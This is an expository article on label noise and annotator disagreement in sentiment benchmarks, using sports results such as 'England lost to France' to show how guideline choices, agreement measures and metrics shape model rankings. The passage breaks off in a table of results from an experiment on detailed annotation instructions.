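# Annotator Disagreement and Label Noise in Sentiment Benchmarks: Sports Results as a Test Case

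## How a sentiment benchmark produces a ranking of models

Sentiment analysis classifies texts by the attitude or feeling they express, usually as positive, negative or neutral. Market researchers and political scientists use it to follow opinion about products and public figures, and machine-learning researchers use it to compare language models. They compare the models on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of texts, each with a gold label that counts as correct. They score each model by how well its labels match the gold labels, then rank the models by score.

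The sentence "England lost to France" reports a result without showing the writer's attitude. A model could reasonably label it negative, because a defeat is bad for the loser, or neutral, because nobody in the sentence expresses an opinion. *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) prints it with the label negative as an example from AmbiSent, its set of 252 deliberately ambiguous sentences. If model A answers negative and model B answers neutral, A gains a point and B does not. Had the paper chosen neutral as the label, B would have gained the point instead, with no change in either model.

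People make that choice before any model runs, and the way they make it differs from one benchmark to the next.

### From a text to a gold label

SemEval, a yearly series of shared evaluations in language processing, has run a contest on Twitter sentiment since 2013. For the fifth edition, described in *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2017) picked topics trending on Twitter, such as Donald Trump and the iPhone, and downloaded tweets that mentioned them. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates, then kept only the topics with at least 100 tweets left.

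Next the organisers needed an annotation guideline, the written instructions for choosing a label. Theirs asked for each tweet's overall sentiment and its sentiment towards a target, meaning the person, team or thing the feeling is about. The two can be opposite. One worked example begins "Saturday without Leeds United is like Sunday dinner" and goes on to complain that the day feels wrong. The organisers marked it weakly negative overall and highly positive towards Leeds United.

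A guideline consists of labelling rules, each a single decision that its writers may or may not state. Rosenthal and colleagues stated that sentiment towards a topic had to be an opinion about the topic itself, not a good or bad event around it. *NEPSEE* (Baral, Nepal and Basnet, 2026), a benchmark of Nepali tweets, has a similar rule for the whole sentence. Annotators were to judge the sentiment the writer expresses, not the event, which would point to a neutral label for "England lost to France".

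Several people then label every text. SemEval used at least five per tweet, recruited through the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower, and threw out the work of anyone who failed too many hidden test questions. Benchmarks usually combine the labels by majority vote, which takes the label that most annotators chose as gold. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, collected five labels for each of 7,026 tweets, about a quarter of them on sport, and published some of the counts. All five annotators labeled a tweet about a lunch meeting "objective", the dataset's word for neutral. A tweet about a 15-year-old with an iPhone X got three votes for objective and two for negative, so the majority vote makes it objective too. A tweet from someone missing their family's cooking got two votes for positive, two for negative and one for objective, so it has no majority label.

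Across the set, all five annotators agreed on 34.4% of tweets, four agreed on 29.7%, and exactly three agreed on 28.0%. In the remaining 7.9%, no label got three votes. After the vote, a 5–0 text and a 3–2 text look the same unless the dataset also includes soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each label.

Benchmark makers have handled split votes differently. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues report that the SemEval organisers of 2013–14 discarded tweets without a majority label, and that the makers of STS-Gold, another Twitter set, discarded the 794 of 3,000 tweets on which their three annotators were not unanimous. The 2017 SemEval organisers discarded none. Where three of five annotators agreed, they accepted that label. Otherwise they converted the five grades to numbers from −2 (strongly negative) to 2 (strongly positive), averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole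 number, moving the cut-off points slightly so that fewer tweets ended up neutral. Votes of −2, −1, −1, 0 and 0 average −0.8, which makes the tweet weakly negative. Two votes of −2, two of 2 and one of 0 average zero, which makes the tweet neutral, and Kenyon-Dean and colleagues object to this result.

AmbiSent works in the reverse order. Crowdworkers wrote sentences to express a prescribed sentiment. Three native English speakers checked each sentence, which stayed in the set if at least two accepted it. Two new groups of 53 people then labeled the sentences to supply the soft labels.

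### Measuring how far annotators agree

The simplest measure of annotator agreement is percent agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, it is the share of annotator pairs whose labels match.

| Sentence | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| I like warm summer evenings. | positive | positive |
| Apple releases a new update of its OS | neutral | neutral |
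| The war has created millions of refugees. | negative | negative |
| Why must we argue all the time? | negative | negative |
| England lost to France. | negative | neutral |

They match on four out of five, so percent agreement is 80%. Some of those matches would occur by luck, however, and Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

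alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement here is 1/5, or 0.20. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all ten (five negative, three neutral, two positive) differ. They match with probability (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1) ÷ (10×9) = 28/90, or about 0.31, so expected disagreement is about 0.69. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.69, or 0.71. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

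The correction can be large. Suppose instead that both annotators call four of the five sentences neutral and split on the last one, negative against neutral. Percent agreement is still 80%. The bag now holds nine neutral labels and one negative, so two draws match with probability 72/90. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.20, equal to the observed disagreement, which makes alpha zero.

By convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 marks data as reliable, and 0.667 is the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions. Sentiment data can fall short of both. NEPSEE's two annotators worked independently, and on the 4,943 sentences that both could place on the scale, they agreed on positive, neutral or negative 65.5% of the time, for an alpha of 0.455. On a five-point scale they agreed exactly on only 49.5% of the sentences, but alpha was higher, at 0.625, because Baral and colleagues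 used the ordinal version, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The annotators gave opposite polarity to just 2.4% of the sentences. They differed mostly over where neutral ends, with one labeling 29.5% of the sentences neutral and the other 45.0%. Baral and colleagues kept only the sentences on which the two agreed about polarity, which left 3,189 after they removed duplicates, and they acknowledge that this makes the benchmark easier than the full collection.

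### From gold labels to a score

A benchmark's creators set aside some of the labelled texts as a test set. Researchers run each model on it and convert the output into one of the permitted labels. Baral and colleagues let models answer "don't know", as the annotators could, but counted that answer as an error. Other test sets have no neutral label. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) tested models on film reviews with a prompt that called for POSITIVE if the review was positive and NEGATIVE otherwise.

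Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label equals the gold label. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes, so a class with ten texts counts as much as a class with a thousand. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of texts the model assigned to the class that have that gold label, and recall is the share of texts with that gold label that the model assigned to the class. F1 therefore equals twice the number of texts correctly assigned to the class, divided by the sum of the number the model assigned to it and the number with that gold label.

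A test set might contain ten texts, six labelled neutral, two positive and two negative. One of the negatives is "England lost to France". Model A uses the positive and negative labels freely, while Model B calls nearly everything neutral.

| Class (gold texts) | A: correct / times used | A: F1 | B: correct / times used | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (6) | 3 / 4 | 0.60 | 6 / 9 | 0.80 |
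| Positive (2) | 2 / 4 | 0.67 | 1 / 1 | 0.67 |
| Negative (2) | 1 / 2 | 0.50 | 0 / 0 | 0.00 |
| **Accuracy** | 6 / 10 | | 7 / 10 | |
| **Macro-F1** | | 0.59 | | 0.49 |

Model B has higher accuracy and model A has higher macro-F1, and both figures are correct. The six neutral texts raise B's accuracy, but the two negatives that B missed carry a third of the total weight in macro-F1.

The choice of metric also affected the ranking in the SemEval contest. The test set had 12,284 English tweets, of which 48.3% were neutral. Rosenthal and colleagues ranked the 38 entries by average recall, the mean of the recall on the three classes. Two systems, DataStories and BB_twtr, tied for first place at 0.681. NNEMBs, fifth in the official ranking, had the highest accuracy, and the system in tenth place ranked thirtieth on accuracy. The organisers preferred average recall because a program that labels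 every tweet neutral gets 0.333 on it, the same as random guessing, but 0.483 on accuracy.

### The test sets in use and the current scores

Several sentiment datasets at least a decade old are still used. SST-2 and SST-5 are the two-class and five-class versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes also consist of film reviews, with two classes, and Financial PhraseBank has three classes. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested three models on all five datasets. Jev is a commercial classifier that picks from fixed options and writes no text, while Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B are open-weight language models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

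| Test set | Classes | Texts | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 25,000 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 872 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 2 | 1,066 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 90.1 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 3 | 970 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 65.2 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 2,210 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 52.8 |

SST-2's test labels are not public, so researchers often use its 872 validation sentences instead. Jev classifies about nine more of these correctly than Qwen. An accuracy of 96.4% on 872 sentences has a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points either way from the choice of sentences alone, which is more than the gap between the two models. On Rotten Tomatoes, Jev's lead is about one sentence. Jev has a clear lead only on Financial PhraseBank, where it scores 5.3 points higher than Qwen. Deußer and colleagues could not rule out that some of the benchmarks were in Jev's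 training data, and they advise caution about its results on long-established English benchmarks.

Scores are also close together in larger pools of models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* tests twelve language models, none from the newest generation, on 10,000 IMDB reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 96.39%, 13 reviews ahead of GPT-5-chat at 96.26%, and the last model scored 91.81%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, beat GPT-4o by 0.3 points. The models tended to fail on the same reviews, which the paper attributes to sarcastic or otherwise unclear texts. On product reviews in two languages, *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) reports 96.2 to 96.8% for the best single model. Counting a review as correct whenever any tested model got it right would raise accuracy to only 98.0%, so about one review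 in fifty was misclassified by every model.

Tweets are far more likely than film reviews to mention sports results, but they have a smaller place in these comparisons. TweetEval, a collection of Twitter tasks, includes the SemEval tweets, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) uses a classifier trained on TweetEval's three-class sentiment data. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) uses tweets about two US Supreme Court decisions and scores each model by its correlation with the mean judgement of three experts instead of using a majority vote. GPT-6 Luna reached 0.816, the older GPT-4 0.789 and Jev 0.740, a wider spread than on the film reviews.

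Among the newer benchmarks in other languages, NEPSEE has the most recent models and the most informative comparison of metrics. On its three-class test set of 479 sentences, Claude Opus 5.5 has a macro-F1 of 0.896, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.891 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.882. NepBERTa, a much smaller model that Baral and colleagues trained on the benchmark's own data, has 0.877. Claude's lead over NepBERTa is 0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.051, so the test does not establish which of the two is better. Both have an accuracy of 0.891.

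On the five-point version, Claude has a higher macro-F1 than NepBERTa, 0.838 to 0.721, and here the interval for the difference excludes zero. Their accuracy is nearly the same, at 0.862 for Claude and 0.863 for NepBERTa. The two metrics give different results because of the extreme classes. Only 14 of the 2,235 training sentences have strongly negative as their sole label, too few for NepBERTa, the smaller model, to learn from, and macro-F1 gives that class the same weight as neutral.

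## What a win, a loss or a rivalry counts as under different definitions of sentiment

Two annotators can agree on what happened in "England lost to France" and still label the sentence differently, because they mean different things by sentiment. *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* (Mohammad, 2016) lists sentences about one side's success against another among the types that people find hard to label. Researchers often ask annotators only whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, and leave them to decide what sentiment means.

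In the slides for the paper, Mohammad separates three things that a sentiment label can describe: the writer's opinion of someone or something, the writer's emotional state, and the emotional impact of an event. Sport needs a finer division. A result affects the public at large in one way and the supporters of one team in another, and its wording can be positive or negative whatever anybody feels about it. That makes five definitions:

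- The writer's emotional state: does the text show that the writer is happy, angry or sad?
- The writer's opinion of a target: what does the writer think of one particular person, team or thing?
- The value of the event: is what happened good or bad for people in general?
- The fortunes of the reader's side: is it good or bad for the team that the annotator supports?
- The polarity of the words: is the vocabulary itself positive or negative?

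Annotators may label a result by how their own team did, even though few guideline writers would tell them to. Mohammad worded one of his questionnaires to discourage this.

### Five sentences under the five definitions

The table compares Mohammad's example of a cheer, "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1", with four variations: the win reported without the cheer, the same result worded as a loss, a taunt aimed at the loser, and a neutral preview of a derby (a match between neighbouring rivals). In every case, the target is Germany and the reader supports Germany.

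| Sentence | Writer's state | Writer's opinion of Germany | Event, for people in general | Reader's side | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yay! France beat Germany 3–1 | positive | negative, by inference | mixed | negative | positive |
| France beat Germany 3–1 | unknown | none | mixed | negative | positive or neutral |
| Germany lost 3–1 to France | unknown | none | mixed | negative | negative |
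| Glad Germany are still such a mess | positive | negative | mixed | negative | mixed |
| The France–Germany derby kicks off at nine | unknown | none | neutral | neutral | neutral |

If the reader supported France, every "negative" in the reader's column would become "positive". An annotator with only three labels to choose from would probably mark "unknown", "none" and "mixed" as neutral. "Germany lost 3–1 to France" would then be neutral if judged by the writer's state, the writer's opinion or the event's general value, but negative if judged by its words. AmbiSent labels the similar sentence "England lost to France" negative, which fits a definition based on the words or on the loser's supporters. A neutral label would fit a definition based on the writer, so the choice of definition can affect how models rank.

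"Finland beat Russia" and "Russia lost to Finland" report the same result, and a writer can choose either wording without holding any opinion. When Finland won this ice hockey match at the 2014 Winter Olympics, people around the world mostly tweeted "Russia lost to Finland". Mohammad attributes this to people's focus on Russia, which was the host nation and had traditionally strong teams. Anyone who measured sentiment by counting negative words that day would have recorded a surge of hostility to the Russian team, even if the people tweeting felt none.

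The definitions differ most on the gibe. Its writer is happy, thinks badly of Germany, and uses one positive word ("glad") and one negative ("mess"). An annotator told only to label "the sentiment" could defend any of the three labels.

A rule that bad events are negative works for another of Mohammad's examples, "The war has created millions of refugees", because almost everybody regards the event as bad. But a football result is good news for one side and bad news for the other, so the rule gives no answer until somebody chooses a side.

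### Mohammad's two questionnaires

Mohammad proposes two ways to put the question to annotators more precisely. The simple questionnaire has one question: "What kind of language is the speaker using?" The answers are positive language (such as success or support), negative language (such as failure or criticism), sarcasm or mockery, partly positive and partly negative language, and neither. Annotators should choose the answer that most people would agree with and ignore their own views. For example, annotators who agree with the statement "Evolution makes no sense" should still label it negative language.

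The longer questionnaire has four items, the first of which covers the speaker's emotional state. In Q2 the annotator names the primary target of opinion, which can be a person, a group, an object or, if there is none of these, an event. Q3 covers the speaker's attitude to that target, and Q4 covers how most people regard it. Annotators can answer "unknown" to Q1 and Q3. Q4 includes the answer "mixed (opposing sides)" for a target that one large group likes and another dislikes.

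Mohammad gives the simple questionnaire's answers for the cheer and the Russian loss. The other entries below come from applying his wording to the remaining sentences.

| Sentence | Simple questionnaire | Q1: state | Q2: target | Q3: attitude | Q4: most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheer | positive language | positive | France, or the win | positive | opposing sides |
| Bare win | positive language, or neither | unknown | the win | unknown | opposing sides |
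| Same result as a loss | negative language | unknown | the loss | unknown | opposing sides |
| Gibe | mockery | positive | Germany | negative | opposing sides |
| Preview | neither | unknown | the match | unknown | no sentiment |

Under the simple questionnaire, the label does not depend on which team the reader supports, and mockery has its own category. The questionnaire does not make clear how to label a sentence that only reports a win. "Beat" reports a success for France, and success is on the list of positive language. But Mohammad also allows "neither" where one side benefits and the text uses no positive or negative language, and he does not say which label applies to "beat". He considers "lost" easy to identify as negative, so the same result can get a different label when the writer makes the loser the subject. The questionnaire also combines emotion, opinion and events in one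 answer, so a researcher cannot tell from a "negative" label what people think of Germany.

The longer questionnaire treats the two bare reports alike, which makes it better suited to match results. Its weak point is Q2, which doesn't offer "none" as an answer even though a bare result expresses no opinion. The table therefore treats bare results like Mohammad's own example "The war has displaced millions", where he answers Q4 for the event itself. For the cheer, one annotator might answer Q2 with "France" and another with the win.

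Mohammad warns that crowdworkers may struggle to tell Q1, Q3 and Q4 apart, and that complicated instructions can do harm if people do not understand them or will not make the effort. He reports no agreement figures for either questionnaire. Äyräväinen and colleagues later used the AmbiSent sentences to test whether detailed instructions help. Even if annotators answered the longer questionnaire perfectly, whoever builds the benchmark would still have to choose the gold label from Q1, where the gibe is positive, or Q3, where it is negative.

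### Whose sentiment a rivalry sentence expresses

A sentence about rivals also involves a holder, the person or group who has the feeling. In "France beat Germany", the holder could be the writer or the French team, and annotators who do not distinguish between them may attribute one's attitude to the other.

A 2013 task at the Text Analysis Conference, an evaluation series run by the US standards agency NIST, required this separation. Mitchell's (2013) *Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation* defines sentiment as a positive or negative emotion, evaluation or judgement, and represents it as a triple of holder, sentiment and target. Holders and targets can be people, organisations or places with governments, so a national team or a club qualifies. "Liverpool despise Everton" gives the triple (Liverpool, negative, Everton). "Liverpool beat Everton" gives none, because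 winning a match is not an emotion, evaluation or judgement, and the winners may respect the team they beat.

Mitchell allows sentiment based on a target's actions. For example, "Kentucky doesn't like Mitch McConnell's stance on gun control" counts as negative sentiment towards McConnell. That sentence states a dislike and gives the action as the reason, whereas a sentence that only reports a result states no like or dislike.

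The distinction was hard for the software of the time. Three teams entered, and the best run had an F1 score of 13.15%, against 72.73% for human experts. Much of the difficulty came from matching names across documents, which has little to do with sentiment, but the systems also sometimes swapped the holder and target of a sentiment.

The writer of "Liverpool despise Everton" reports a feeling and may not share it. Deng and Wiebe, in *MPQA 3.0*, a corpus of news and other texts, record this by nesting one holder inside another. In their example, a sentence about an imam who issued a fatwa against Salman Rushdie for insulting the Prophet, the imam is negative towards the insult according to the writer, and the annotation does not attribute that attitude to the writer. The same scheme would record that, according to the writer, Liverpool are negative towards Everton. An annotator who gives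 the whole sentence one label has to leave out either the club's feeling or the fact that the writer expresses none.

### Inferring a side from an event

The writer of "Yay! France beat Germany 3–1" states no opinion of Germany, but most readers would infer that the writer wanted Germany to lose. Deng and Wiebe (2014) turned inferences of this kind into rules in *Sentiment Propagation via Implicature Constraints*. They start from events that help something (goodFor) or harm it (badFor). Each event has an agent that causes it and an object that it affects. "France beat Germany" fits the pattern of a badFor event with France as agent and Germany as object.

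The rules work in both directions between the writer's sentiment towards the event and the writer's sentiment towards the two parties:

- If the event is goodFor, the writer feels the same way about the event, the agent and the object.
- If the event is badFor, the writer feels the same way about the event and the agent, and the opposite way about the object.

"Yay!" shows that the writer likes the event. The event is badFor, so the writer is positive towards France and negative towards Germany. If "Unfortunately" replaces "Yay!", both signs flip. Annotators must identify the agent carefully when the result is worded as a loss. If someone treats "Germany lost to France" as a goodFor event with Germany as agent, because Germany is the grammatical subject, the rules would make a gleeful French supporter positive towards both teams.

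From "France beat Germany" alone, Deng and Wiebe's program can infer only that a writer who favours one team probably disfavours the other. The program gives each party a positive and a negative score that add up to 1, starting at 0.5 each. Five existing sentiment tools and word lists then vote on whether the writer has said anything favourable or unfavourable, and each vote is worth 0.1. If one of them finds a favourable word about France, France has 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. A badFor link allows only opposite signs, so it passes 0.6 to Germany's negative score and 0.4 to its positive score, and the program classifies the writer as negative towards Germany. Without that word, the link passes on 0.5 and 0.5, which the program treats as neutral.

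Deng and Wiebe found that the program had an 89% chance of passing a sentiment on correctly. They tested it on 134 editorials and blog posts about the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. Of the 2,617 parties to events in these texts, the annotators marked the writer as neutral towards only eight. *Benefactive/Malefactive Event and Writer Attitude Annotation* (Deng, Choi and Wiebe, 2013), which added the annotations to an existing set of documents, reports that two people independently marked the writers' attitudes on a sample, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89. People evidently make such inferences reliably when the text is partisan, but these figures don't show how reliable the inferences are in match reports, whose writers may favour neither side.

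The same reasoning applies to people mentioned in the sentence. *An Account of Opinion Implicatures* (2014) gives the example of a mother who is upset that a tree fell on a boy, and concludes that she feels positively towards him. Likewise, "The coach is upset that Germany lost" implies that the coach supports Germany but leaves the writer's preference unknown.

All these inferences are defeasible, meaning that further information can cancel them, and sport often provides such information. A French supporter may admire the German team and enjoy the win all the more for that, so "negative towards Germany" may mean only that the supporter wanted Germany to lose that match. Careful annotators disagree about how far to take these inferences. In MPQA 3.0, both annotators of the sentence "President Mugabe's reelection has been praised by OAU" marked a positive attitude to the re-election, but only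 one marked a positive attitude to Mugabe. Borderline cases of this kind made up 29% of their disagreements. An annotator labelling the cheer must likewise decide whether the supporter likes only the win or also the winner.

### Rival firms and products

Competing firms raise the same problem, but financial researchers have a reason to resolve it differently, since they want to know whether news is good for a company. For *A Multi-Source Entity-Level Sentiment Corpus for the Financial Domain*, Daudert (2020) collected 3,811 news articles, reports and investors' posts about car makers. He distinguishes subjective sentiment, which is what an author thinks or feels, from factual sentiment, which follows from a reported fact. The corpus includes both, and the annotators judged each text from the point of view of a named company.

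Under that rule, a plain statement of fact can be positive or negative. In Daudert's guideline, "Ford's CEO got injured in a car crash" is negative for Ford and a new collaboration with Tesla is positive. "Toyota outsold Ford in July" would be negative for Ford and positive for Toyota. Both labels are clear because the annotator knows which company's perspective to take before reading the sentence.

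One investor was glad that Ford "is such a mess" and urged the company to "keep screwing up new models". This resembles a gibe at a rival. Daudert labels its subjective sentiment positive and its factual sentiment negative. An investor who has bet on a falling share price can welcome bad news, so the author's mood doesn't reliably indicate the company's prospects.

Naming the company did not remove all disagreement. Three annotators with backgrounds in finance or business reached a Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does, of 0.56 for positive, neutral and negative labels. Agreement was 0.60 on investors' posts and only 0.37 on news, where authors seldom reveal a feeling and annotators have to judge the facts. Some of the disagreement may come from the scale, since annotators moved a slider between −1 and 1, and Daudert counted any movement away from zero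 as positive or negative.

The writer of "This phone takes better photos than that one" evaluates both phones and has opposite attitudes to the two targets. Mohammad's simple questionnaire includes an answer option for this, partly positive and partly negative language. Someone who writes "This phone outsold that one" reports a sales result without evaluating either phone.

### What annotators must do with reported events

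In *SoccEval*, Ramirez, Garber and Wang (2017) annotated football match reports to rate players. Annotators marked goals, saves, fouls and other events as facts, which carry no polarity, and judgements of a player as opinions, which are positive or negative. This distinction is harder to apply to real sentences. One worked example describes "a dangerous free-kick to the far corner that drew a fine save". The model annotation marks the free-kick and the save as facts but leaves out "dangerous" and "fine", the two words in which the reporter judges the players. The opinion types also include "accomplishment", so an annotator could mark a trophy as a positive opinion when it is equally a fact.

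Ramirez and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and found 0.47 for marking facts and 0.40 for marking opinions. For the polarity of an opinion it was 0.67, about the minimum for tentative conclusions. Annotators agreed more on whether an opinion was praise or criticism than on which passages expressed opinions. They could choose how much text to mark, and most knew little about football, which lowered the first two figures. The final collection has only 34 documents, nearly all of them reports of Chelsea matches.

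Because political journalists rarely state their opinions outright, Hamborg and Donnay (2021), in *NewsMTSC*, asked annotators to imagine being a journalist and then judge the author's attitude to one underlined person. Under the instructions, authors can convey an attitude by word choice, such as "freedom fighters" or "terrorists", or by describing something negative that a person did. Annotators should also consider only the person, not the event. These rules conflict for "Germany lost to France" with Germany underlined. Reporting something bad about Germany suggests a negative label, but the bad thing is the event, which suggests a neutral one.

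Hamborg and Donnay dealt with such conflicts mainly by leaving sentences out. They kept an example only if at least four of its five crowdworkers chose the same polarity, and 50.6% of examples remained. Agreement beyond chance was 0.74 on the examples they kept and 0.50 across all the crowdworkers' labels, including those from people who failed the quality checks. They wanted to exclude sentences on which randomly chosen readers would disagree. Bare results between rivals would be obvious candidates for removal, so a high score on such a dataset is no evidence of how a model handles them.

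*Entity-Level Sentiment* (Rønningstad, Klinger and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach for Norwegian newspaper reviews, labelling sentiment towards each person and organisation. Its guidelines treat pure statements of fact as neutral and discourage the use of outside knowledge. Under these rules, "The Rolling Stones album sold over 22 million copies" expresses no sentiment towards the band, although selling 22 million albums is plainly a success. A bare report of a win would also be neutral. The guidelines' glossary is looser, since it extends sentiment analysis to information that gives a positive or negative impression of somebody.

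The five annotators, all students of language processing, agreed fairly well with the final labels (average kappa 0.71 for whole documents and 0.72 for sentences). Rønningstad and colleagues traced some of the remaining disagreement to world knowledge. Some annotators gave a positive or negative label when a review mentioned a person whom most people consider good or bad, even if it expressed no feeling. The project leader changed these labels to neutral. Similarly, an annotator who knows that two clubs are bitter rivals can read hostility into a fixture list.

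The annotators also had to decide when an attitude to a group extends to its members. In a review of the band The Strokes, they counted some criticism of the band as negative towards its singer and leader, Julian Casablancas, but not towards the guitarist Nick Valensi. Anyone labelling the sentiment towards the goalkeeper in "The defence was a disgrace" has to make the same kind of judgement.

The next table shows how each set of rules would label "Germany lost to France" with Germany as the target. Only two of the projects worked with tweets, where such sentences are common, so the labels are inferred from the rules rather than taken from annotators.

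| Project | Material | Label for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and colleagues | tweets | neutral: a bad event is not an opinion of the target |
| Baral and colleagues | Nepali tweets | neutral: the writer expresses nothing |
| Ramirez and colleagues | football reports | no polarity: events are facts |
| Rønningstad and colleagues | Norwegian reviews | neutral: pure facts carry no sentiment |
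| Hamborg and Donnay | US political news | neutral or negative, or removal if too few agree |
| Daudert | texts about car makers | negative: the fact is bad for the named side |

### The case for each label, and the evidence from fans and players

The best argument for labelling a result positive or negative starts from how people use sentiment analysis. Mohammad notes that many applications need to identify good and bad events. An analyst who follows a company or a club gains little from a system that labels every profit warning and every defeat neutral. In news, an annotator who labels only explicit opinions will also miss the attitudes that writers convey through the facts they select. Defeats make supporters unhappy, so a report of one seems a fair sign of how they feel.

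The opposing argument is that a bare result has no opinion holder, so an annotator who gives it a polar label has to take a side that the writer did not. Two equally careful annotators who support different teams would take opposite sides. The label also depends on whether the writer put the winner or the loser first, which, as the Russian defeat showed, can depend on who was in the news.

Data on fans support the claim that results affect feelings, provided we know which side each person is on. *Catching Stray Balls* (Hill, 2025) matched about 13 million Reddit posts from the forums of English football clubs to results, and used an automatic classifier to score each post from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). During matches the average score was −0.25 when the club lost, −0.11 when it drew and 0.07 when it won. Up to eight hours after kick-off the averages were −0.17, −0.09 and 0.06. The gap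 of 0.32 between wins and losses during matches is only a little over half the standard deviation of all posts in the forums (0.58). The scores therefore overlap, with many non-negative posts after defeats and many negative posts after wins.

In March 2023 Arsenal fell two goals behind Bournemouth and won in the 97th minute. Hill found short bursts of positive posts after Arsenal's first two goals, followed by a quick return to negative ones. Labelling all those posts "positive" because Arsenal won would mislabel posts from much of the match.

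Hill's evidence supports a positive or negative label when the side is fixed in advance, as with a post in a club's forum or a company that Daudert names to his annotators. It does not apply to "England lost to France" with no named side, because an anonymous writer could support either team or neither. Neutral is then the better label under any definition based on the writer's sentiment, and a positive or negative label needs a rule for whose loss counts.

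The link is weaker over whole seasons. Kollrack, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *The triumphs and tragedies of fandom*, compared the win percentages of the 32 NFL teams in 2011–2014 with the average sentiment of tweets about them. The correlation was 0.33, so a linear fit explains about 11% of the variation between teams. With only 32 teams, the 95% interval is roughly −0.02 to 0.61, which just includes zero. Expectations may partly explain the weak correlation, since a narrow win can disappoint a strong team's supporters as much as a defeat disappoints others.

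The difference was clearer within games. On a scale from 1 to 9, tweets about the eventual winners and losers started close together, at 6.14 and 6.09, and ended at 6.12 and 5.77. However, the tool used to calculate these averages scores one word at a time. Kollrack and colleagues report that words such as "win" and "victory" raised the winners' average and "lose" lowered the losers'. A tweet that only reports a win or a loss therefore counts as happy or sad, whatever its author feels. Part of the association between results and sentiment comes from the tool, which has the disputed labelling rule built in. Hill's classifier takes whole posts into account, but it was also trained on labelled examples, and if the labellers marked reported defeats as negative, it would score them as negative too.

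What players say after matches is the strongest evidence against inferring feelings from results. *iMiGUE-Speech* (Kakouros, Kang and Chen, 2026) studied press conferences after Grand Slam tennis matches, using a dataset of 359 videos whose emotional labels depend on who won. An automatic text classifier rated the words of 95.4% of winners and 87.1% of losers as positive. If the match result were the gold label for each transcript, the classifier would be right about 95.4% of the winners and 12.9% of the losers, an average recall of 54%, which is hardly better than guessing. Either the classifier is very poor or, more plausibly, the result is a bad label for what a player says.

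The classifier had only two labels, positive and negative, so it had to give one of them to even a polite, factual answer. Press conferences also reward composure, and a player who praises an opponent may still be miserable. When Kakouros and colleagues ran a second tool on the sound of the voices, it classed 85.2% of the losers as predominantly sad, which fits the match results much better, but it also classed 64.7% of the winners that way. No human listener checked either tool's answers in the comparison, so the percentages cannot establish how the players felt. The results do show that the same defeat can be labeled positive from the words, sad from the voice and negative from the score.

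## Whether detailed instructions make annotators agree

If annotators label "England lost to France" differently because they mean different things by sentiment, one remedy is to have them all follow the same written definition. Äyräväinen and colleagues tried this in the spring of 2025 with 106 crowdworkers, half of whom received detailed instructions. That half agreed with each other less than the other half did, although the researchers had predicted they would agree more.

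### The AmbiSent experiment

AmbiSent has 252 sentences, 28 in each of nine types. Some types contain a conflict, such as two people with opposite opinions ("I liked it, but my girlfriend disliked it") or one person with opposite opinions of two targets. Others, including sarcasm, rhetorical questions and prayers, need interpretation. Sports results belong to the perspective-dependent type. Each type has seven sentences for each of four intended labels (positive, negative, neutral and mixed). The intended label is the sentiment the researchers asked the writer to express.

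The researchers randomly assigned the crowdworkers, all adult native speakers of English, to two groups of 53. The minimal instructions imitated those of well-known sentiment datasets. They listed the four labels, gave one example each of a positive and a mixed sentence, and asked annotators to be objective. The detailed instructions defined sentiment as an opinion, attitude, appraisal, feeling or emotion expressed in text. They also gave three examples of each label and a rule for each of the nine types, drawing partly on Mohammad's advice. Annotators had to label perspective-dependent sentences by their sentiment-bearing words, so "England beat France" was positive and "England lost to France" was negative. When a sentence expressed feelings about two targets, they had to label it by the stronger feeling and use "mixed" only if the feelings were equally strong.

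Annotators could look back at their instructions at any time. Seven days later, they reread the instructions and relabelled 72 of the sentences, eight of each type, which let the researchers measure how often people gave a sentence the same label twice. The researchers replaced anyone who failed more than one of six attention checks.

Annotators given detailed instructions agreed less than those given minimal ones, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.53) against 0.59 (0.56 to 0.63). When the researchers reshuffled people between the groups 5,000 times, a gap that large appeared in fewer than 1% of the shuffles. Annotators in the detailed group also repeated their own labels slightly less often, 76.8% against 80.2%, though that difference could be chance.

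The detailed group's majority vote matched the intended label for 86% of the sentences, compared with 79% for the minimal group. The table gives this figure for each type, along with the share of sentences that people labeled the same way a week later.

| Sentence type | Majority matches intended label: detailed / minimal | Same label a week later: detailed / minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad event | 93% / 96% | 76% / 81% |
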